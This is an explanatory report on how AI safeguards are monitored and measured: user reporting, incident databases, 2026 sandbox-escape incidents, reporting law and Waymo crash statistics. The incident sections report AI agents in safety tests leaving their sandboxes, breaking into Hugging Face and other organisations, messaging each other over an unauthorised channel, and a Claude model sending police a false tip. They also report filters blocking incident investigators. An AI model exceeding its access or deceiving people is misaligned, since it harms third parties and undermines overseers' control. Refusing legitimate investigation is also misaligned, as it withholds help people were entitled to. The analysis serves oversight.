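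City AM's *ChatGPT* asks how often these interventions prevent harm, which readers can't tell from OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's replies. They also can't work out how many of the 1.2 million people got a bad answer by applying the 9% of responses that still broke the rules. The tests included prompts that OpenAI had chosen for being high-risk, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

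OpenAI also claimed that the new model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, which concerns the weakness it had admitted in August. heise online's *ChatGPT* notes that "reliable" means the model behaved as OpenAI's own specification prescribes. It also matters whether the 95% applies to whole conversations or single replies. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being unsuitable, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsuitable reply.

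OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes updates for cases where risk emerges gradually through subtle or changing cues. OpenAI evidently still saw room for improvement more than six months after publishing the 95% figure. Outsiders would find this part of the safeguard especially hard to check with public data, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used contain no more than two user messages.

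### Reports from users

Users sometimes notice problems that a company's classifiers don't look for, as they did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this problem was unusually easy to spread on social media because it seemed to affect everyone and the examples were often funny or shocking. A fault that affects only a few people and produces dull examples is unlikely to spread this way, however much it harms them.

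Dai and colleagues propose a system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a bad experience, and an administrator groups the reports, looks for patterns and acts on them. They know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use. Vaccine safety monitoring in the United States already works this way. Officials compare how often people report an illness after a vaccine with how often it would normally occur, and investigate if the reported rate is unexpectedly high.

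Grouping makes scattered reports useful. If the pharmacy's chatbot misstates the dose of one children's medicine to 200 customers and 2% of them report it, the chain gets four reports. Staff would miss these among 400 complaints about slow replies and delivery times. Sorting the complaints by medicine would show that four parents had the same problem, which is a good reason to check the chatbot's answer that day.

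User reports are much better at revealing a problem than at measuring how common it is. A company may hear from only 2% of affected customers without knowing it, and that share will change if the company makes its reporting form easier to find. People also can't report an error they haven't noticed. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and serious incidents alone are unlikely to be enough for generative AI in health, and want organisations to look for problems before anyone reports them.

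### Monitoring in hospitals

Medical AI has stricter regulation than most other AI products, but monitoring after release is often limited there too. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This figure doesn't show how many tools go unmonitored, because hospitals may monitor tools that came without a plan and manufacturers may not follow the plans they wrote. The paper also describes the checks that do take place as manual, sporadic and reactive.

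*From Bench to Bedside*, a study of how to govern AI in health care, quotes the FDA's 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

Few AI medical devices have reports of harm or malfunction after release, which may mean that the devices are safe or that people rarely recognise and report the harm they do. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found such reports for 5.2% of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which studied the FDA's database of these reports, found much of the information missing, vague or misleading.

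Dolin and colleagues focus on tools that make predictions, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of a disease, and leave out chatbots. These tools can get worse even if no one changes them. A hospital may begin to treat older patients, a disease may become more common in winter, or new guidelines may change how doctors diagnose it. Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals first test whether their patients or diagnoses have changed, then whether the tool's accuracy has fallen by more than an amount they chose beforehand.

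The second test needs correct diagnoses to compare with the predictions, and these can be slow or expensive to get. The tool's success can also obscure them. If it warns of an infection and the doctor treats the patient in time, the infection may never develop, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

To have a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, a hospital would need about 680 confirmed diagnoses from before the change and another 680 from after it. At 100 diagnoses a month, collecting the second set takes nearly seven months. A decline in one group of patients can be even harder to detect. If accuracy drops from 90% to 60% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, the hospital's average falls by only 1.5 points.

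## Incident records and near misses

An incident record starts from a single event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, whereas monitoring looks for patterns across many uses. Investigators can work back from the event to find out which safeguard failed and why.

Outsiders learn about many of these events from two public collections, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The AIM is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such databases now list thousands of incidents, but draw on news reports and capture only a fraction of the harm AI causes.

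### From an event to a record

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a parent to give a child too much medicine, and the child is ill for two days. Before anyone can learn from this, someone has to notice the harm, link it to the chatbot, report it, record it and analyse it, and some cases are lost at every step.

The parent may not notice the overdose because the child was already ill. A doctor who does notice it may never hear about the chatbot. A parent who knows the chatbot was wrong may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, and a journalist may not think the case worth a story. Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

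Someone then has to turn the report into an entry with a date, a system and a type of harm, and collections follow different rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which had 44 entries by June 2026. METR includes only cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, so the pharmacy's error would not qualify. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how much it did to hide this.

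Even the date of an entry can be misleading. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is dated 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, although the earliest happened in April. Counting such entries by month would show when incidents were disclosed rather than when they happened.

To find out why the chatbot gave the wrong dose, an analyst needs to know the model version, the deployer's instructions and which filters were running. The chain may have logged all of this, but newspaper stories rarely include it.

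These losses multiply. If people notice half of the chatbot's harmful errors, link a fifth of those to the chatbot, and report a tenth of those they link, only 1 harmful error in 100 is recorded. If a newspaper story about chatbots and wrong doses then makes parents twice as likely to link an error to the chatbot, the number of records doubles even though the chatbot is no worse than before.

### Who learned what in summer 2026

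AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests, and several of these incidents are documented in detail. The records show how long a company can hold a false belief about its safeguards while evidence against that belief is available.

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing experimental models in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team observed cases of such access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unauthorised channel. By the end of May, people at OpenAI had evidence that the sandboxes were not isolated.

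This knowledge did not reach everyone who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the suspicious activity to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed a route it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that problem did not know about the agents' message channel or understand its significance. OpenAI had learned that the service was insecure but wrongly believed that the repair was enough, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

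They broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July. The company detected the intrusion and, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. It did not know which model the agents used, but considered both a commercial model whose safeguards someone had evaded and an openly available model without restrictions. It did not mention a developer's own safety test as a possible source.

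Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems and began to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attacker.

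OpenAI had believed that its test environment kept agents away from other companies' systems. It learned otherwise partly because the victim of the intrusion had kept good records. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, a week after the intrusion, it still described the environment as "highly isolated".

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar on 23 July. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

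Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had believed this itself. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. A stronger sandbox might have helped OpenAI, whose agents got through a barrier it had trusted. The barrier Anthropic trusted didn't exist, so it needed someone to check the connection before the test began.

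Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the incidents, nor had the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published. The transcripts of the earliest had been available since April. Anthropic might eventually have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure, but for about three months nothing had prompted it to look. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic later paused some training as well as cybersecurity tests.

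### What further searches found

The UK's AISI reported another case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the failure did not result from a mistaken belief that the test was isolated.

Anthropic then widened its search and found a fourth break-in, which the July search, though large and fast, had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this break-in, which Anthropic reported on 9 September. SecurityWeek adds that the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. The model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and considered that they might belong to an unrelated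 third party in only 1%.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request.

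One case became public in more detail. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. Anthropic told the police in October, more than 11 weeks later, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

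Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic discovered these cases in late September and has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. The cases show that a model with limited internet access may not stay within the limits, though it is easy to assume it will after fixing a sandbox.

A plot of Anthropic's incidents by disclosure date would show none before 30 July and then a sudden rise. Much of that rise came from searching for incidents. At least one model had been breaking into real systems since April, before any incident had been disclosed.

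### What a record can prove

A single incident, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox meant to prevent it, can disprove the claim that a safeguard always works. But it doesn't show how often the safeguard worked, because successful containment rarely produces a report. To calculate a failure rate, an analyst also needs a measure of exposure, such as the number of agent runs in the sandbox.

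Anthropic's July review is unusual because it supplies such a number. The company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found break-ins in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. (Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts them as one incident.)

The incident rate depends heavily on how exposure is measured. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is 1 in 120 million. If the models had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those 481 million sessions, the second rate makes them look thousands of times safer than they were when they had the opportunity.

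A useful record must also state which safeguards were active. In both companies' tests, the models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, because the testers wanted to know what the models could do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100. Someone who used the July incident to estimate the danger from ordinary ChatGPT could therefore overestimate it by at least that much.

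OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, OpenAI had monitors but was not running them on these evaluations. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a test on known events, and OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the improved monitor produced this result, it may do worse on a new incident.

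A detailed record can also suggest causes. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. This is strong evidence that agents went out of bounds when they were stuck, though OpenAI would need to rerun the evaluation without the unsolved tasks to find out how much removing them would help.

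Comparisons between incidents are much weaker evidence. Of the models in Anthropic's first three incidents, the oldest continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic notes that this pattern is consistent with newer models having improved, but that three isolated incidents are not a controlled experiment. The models had different tasks and different evidence that the target was real, so the newest may have stopped because its evidence was the clearest.

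Hugging Face's account also records a harmful side effect of safeguards. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A developer could easily miss this kind of over-refusal if it tested only everyday harmless requests.

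### Near misses

OpenAI's alert on 27 June was close to a near miss. The agents had gone beyond their permitted bounds, somebody had noticed, and no break-in at Hugging Face had yet happened. Events like this are valuable because they are usually more common than disasters.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose ten times a year, and pharmacists at the counter catch nine of the ten. In a typical year, the chain has nine near misses and one injury. If an update doubles the errors, the chain should expect 18 near misses and two injuries a year. Two injuries would not look alarming, because the old version would have led to two or more in about a quarter of years. But it would have led to 18 or more near misses in only about 1 year in 200. The chain will therefore probably notice the change only if it counts near misses.

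Each catch is both a failure of the chatbot and a success for the pharmacist, but people who look only at the outcome tend to see the success. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this by asking students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

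In further experiments, participants chose between a risky and a safer course, for example when deciding whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm was likely. Those who knew about earlier near misses took the risky option more often. Dillon and Tinsley found that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, which suggests they had not simply learned from experience that the danger was smaller than they thought.

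The way people describe a near miss seems to affect how much risk they take afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. The scenarios included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. The pharmacy chain could therefore record "a pharmacist stopped an overdose" and add what would have happened on a busier day.

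Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that something similar happens with AI, but offer no data. They argue that when a system works satisfactorily, people's reliance on it can grow faster than the evidence justifies, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The experiments also don't prove that OpenAI's staff misread the June alert in this way. A simpler explanation is that the people who could have stopped the tests did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded more quickly to some of the early signs.

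METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. The public account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### How aviation collects them

Aviation has a system for sharing reports of near misses, partly because of an accident that a warning from another airline might have prevented. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

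In 1976 the United States introduced the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send accounts of hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns, issues warnings and makes the reports public. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

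People who made a mistake therefore have a reason to report it, even if nobody else noticed. Users can't tell from the reports how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns them about this. But a single report is enough reason for other airlines to check an approach procedure.

Mengesha and colleagues say that AI lacks the institutions needed for consistent incident reporting. Anthropic learned from a competitor's public statement about a major break-in that it should check its test environments, much as TWA could have learned from United's near miss. Under a confidential reporting scheme, an OpenAI engineer who saw agents reach the internet in May could have reported it at once, and other developers could have checked their own sandboxes two months earlier.

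AI companies would find such a scheme harder to run than airlines do. A detailed report of how an agent escaped could help attackers, so the organisation receiving it would need to remove more than names. Protection from penalties reassures a pilot who fears losing a licence, but it would do little for a company that fears a lawsuit or bad publicity.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and with the most serious kinds. The main duties in the EU and two US states are:

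| Law | Who must report | Which events | Deadline | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a violation of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
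| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, but not deployers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

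The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to begin days later. A hospital or employer in the EU may therefore have no AI-specific duty to report a serious incident for another year or more, though other laws, such as those on medical devices or data protection, may still apply.

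Other deployers will learn little from most of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the two state laws don't require public disclosure either. They also argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious.

California's law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion in which nobody is hurt, like the one at Hugging Face, would be reportable under these headings only if it met the conditions for deception, and a near miss usually wouldn't meet them.

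US officials have begun to fill part of this gap. On the day of Anthropic's October disclosure, Ghaffary reports, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to tell affected parties about security incidents involving their models. The requirement would help someone in the position of the Philadelphia police, but only after the company had discovered the incident.

### Whether real incidents trigger these duties

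In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to find out whether the required monitoring and reporting happen when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records from the AIID and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse. They then used a program to search the reports for keywords that would indicate compliance with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

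In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the EU requires. Among incidents serious enough for the EU's reporting duty, 82.9% contained no evidence of a formal report. Companies withdrew, suspended or recalled the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Of the cases relevant to data protection, 92.2% contained too little information for a judgement.

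Mumtaz and colleagues misleadingly call many of these cases non-compliant. The EU's high-risk duties had not taken effect when the incidents occurred, and many happened outside the EU. A news story may also leave out a company's monitoring because the reporter didn't ask about it. The figures measure how often public reports show evidence of good practice, and the true rate of good practice could be much higher.

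Mumtaz and colleagues compared the 480 incidents by who discovered them. Companies' internal monitoring detected 24, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts revealed the other 456. Of the internally detected incidents, 87.5% fully or partly met the EU monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of the others. The researchers caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that incidents resolved internally may never become public.

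A more basic problem with the comparison is that the program used the method of detection as part of its evidence that monitoring existed. An incident caught by internal monitoring would therefore score well on whether the company had internal monitoring, so the large gap is partly a product of the scoring. The count of 24 is more informative. It means that someone other than the company noticed almost all the failures in the public record, but not that companies detect only 5% of their failures.

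### Comparing one year with another

A deployer or regulator may still want to use incident records to judge whether a kind of harm is getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues explain why a rising count can't settle this. Their argument amounts to a simple formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harm that enters the record

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, people may be using the system twice as much, each use may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may be reporting twice as large a share of incidents. Comparing two periods rules out the last explanation if the recorded share stays the same. A database that always captures 1% of cases will badly understate the total but show the right trend. The trend will be wrong if the share changes, as it did when Anthropic began to search its transcripts.

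Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and what period is covered. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available sources, and declines to answer if the evidence is too poor. For example, when exposure is rising, the trend is "escalating" if harm per use is also rising and "mitigating" if harm per use is falling.

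They tried this on conversations in which people in the US sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. A search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, 1 individual case remained in 2024 and 3 in 2025.

The AIID, by contrast, contained 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from 2 to between about 10,000 and 110,000. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each described large numbers of conversations, one of which was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

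Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimates from other sources, including OpenAI's percentages, ChatGPT's weekly user numbers and each chatbot's share of web traffic:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an unsuitable reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Unsuitable replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

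By these estimates, the average conversation became safer, but the total number of bad ones grew. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to "unclassifiable".

The totals are probably much too high. They are based on the share of unsuitable replies in OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. An equally large exaggeration in both years would not affect the trend. But the fall from 60% to 33% comes from those same tests, so it isn't independent evidence that OpenAI's safeguards improved.

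Deliberate misuse is even harder to track over time. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud, but only by using a broad population as the measure of exposure rather than the people fraudsters had targeted. Failed attempts usually go unreported, so the cases most likely to be missing are those in which a safeguard stopped someone.

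## Measuring the harm itself

An incident record begins with a case that somebody noticed. To find out how much harm a safeguard prevents, a deployer needs a count of harm that doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the AI system. Researchers rarely collect one. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for judging qualities of AI systems such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Of these, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output (some assessed both), and the papers included little discussion of how the measures relate to harm that users experience.

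To measure the harm from wrong doses, the pharmacy chain would need five things:

1. A definition of the harm, fixed in advance. For example, a customer goes to hospital within a week after taking the wrong dose of a medicine she had asked the chatbot about.
2. A count of cases that doesn't depend on the chain noticing them.
3. The exposure, here the number of customers who asked about a dose.
4. A comparison group of similar customers who had a different safeguard or none.
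5. A record of which safeguards were running for each customer at the time.

The chain can get the exposure and the safeguard record from its own logs, and it can create a comparison group by assigning customers at random. But hospitals have the count of harms, and they don't know who used the chatbot.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a harm happens to a share p1 of people without a safeguard and a share p2 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

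n ≈ 7.84 × (p1 + p2) ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The 7.84 is 2.8 squared. A count of rare events typically varies by about its own square root, and the expected gap between the groups has to be 2.8 times as large as the gap's typical chance variation. Of that 2.8, 1.96 is the threshold for statistical significance, and the other 0.84 limits the chance of missing a real effect to one in five.

The heart-drug trial CAST had about 750 patients per group, more than the 400 or so that the formula gives for its death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%. Most harms from AI systems are probably much rarer. To detect the halving of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, a deployer needs about 470,000 users per group. If the harm affects 1 in 1,000,000, it needs about 47 million.

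In both cases, about 47 people in the unprotected group and 24 in the protected group will have been harmed by the end. Detecting a smaller effect takes more cases of harm. Testing the hypothetical scam filter that cut losses from 40 to 30 per million conversations would take about 5.5 million conversations per group.

The next table applies the formula in reverse, assuming that each deployer splits its users into two equal groups and that every case is recorded. The first three deployers are invented, and the last has about as many weekly users as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in October 2025.

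| Deployer | People per group | Rarest harm whose halving it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Employer with a 500-person pilot | 250 | About 1 in 5 |
| Hospital with 30,000 admissions a year | 15,000 | About 1 in 320 |
| Bank with 2 million customers | 1 million | About 1 in 21,000 |
| Chatbot with 800 million users | 400 million | About 1 in 8.5 million |

If records capture only one case in ten, each deployer needs ten times as many people. The hospital can keep good records of what happens to its patients but has too few to study rare harms. The company behind the chatbot has plenty of users but usually doesn't know what happens to them.

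Some harms, such as catastrophes, are too rare to measure however many users a deployer has. Randomly assigning users also doesn't help much when the victims are people other than the user, as in fraud, or when the harm affects everyone at once, as it would if chatbots gradually made public debate worse.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the most complete outcome data of any AI system, though ten years ago it seemed that collecting enough might be impractical. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver, measured by deaths. The figure comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the US death rate for human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven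 Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes RAND's illustration that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even that would show only that the cars are no worse than people. A company would need roughly 2.4 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that its cars halve the death rate, even if it treated the human rate as exactly known. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common. RAND gives a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take about 4 million miles instead of 275 million.

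Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, passed that distance long ago. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

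The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has since made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was deciding what to count as a crash. Companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas people often don't report real collisions. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

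They judged 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes to be possibly reportable, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). If they had instead counted all 372 driverless crashes in their sample, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Their judgements were subjective, but they counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raised Waymo's rate.

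Waymo also publishes running totals, which had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 where the benchmark predicts 58. The company and the IIHS researchers agree closely on the overall reduction in injury crashes, but much less on the rates behind it:

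| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figures | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All cities, driverless Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| All cities, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| San Francisco, driverless Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| San Francisco, human drivers | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Reduction | 90% | 76% |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo raises its benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and adjusts it to match the streets where its taxis drive. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Either baseline is defensible, but a company that could choose between them after seeing the results could considerably change how safe its cars appear. Waymo's cars still have a 47% lower rate of injury crashes than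 human drivers when Waymo's own, higher crash rate for San Francisco is compared with the institute's lower human rate.

Other data point the same way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison based on insurance claims, which also found substantial reductions. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

### Objections to the comparison

The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but at the human rate there would have been only about one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. Waymo's total mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't answer RAND's question about deaths alone.

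Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which also affects the injury figures because fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias but also, reasonably, a possible benefit to the public. The benefit would shrink if empty taxis added enough traffic. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's. At the injury rates the institute found, though, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five times as far as human drivers for the same trips to cause as many injury crashes.

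Streetsblog's stronger objection is that the study counts only collisions, so it leaves out cars that pass stopped school buses, block ambulances or park in bike lanes. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorway crash in which an SUV hit a pickup truck while trying to drive around a Waymo, and the truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If a driverless car provokes a crash like this without being hit, the comparison will miss it.

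The results may not apply elsewhere. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Other companies' cars may be more or less safe, and outsiders can't tell, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage.

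Missing mileage data limits the results for Waymo too. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by time of day, the researchers can't tell whether Waymo's cars are worse at driving in the dark or do more of their driving then.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how poorer data limits this kind of measurement. It divides the number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database by miles driven in California. The monthly count rose very slightly while the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. The average rate, 1.67 incidents per million miles, was close to a national human crash rate of about 2.1. But the incidents came from several states while the mileage covered only California, and the database includes near misses that no human driver would report.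 The paper warns against reading much into this comparison.

Even the best of these studies measures the effect of replacing a human driver, not the effect of a particular safeguard. For instance, Waymo's staff can remotely advise cars that get stuck, but the crash comparison doesn't show how many crashes this prevents. To find out, the company would have to compare similar trips with and without the help, or with two versions of it.

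### What chatbots and agents lack

The comparison with human drivers is possible because companies must report crashes, Waymo publishes its mileage, and police have recorded human crashes for decades. Chatbots and AI agents mostly lack equivalents of all three.

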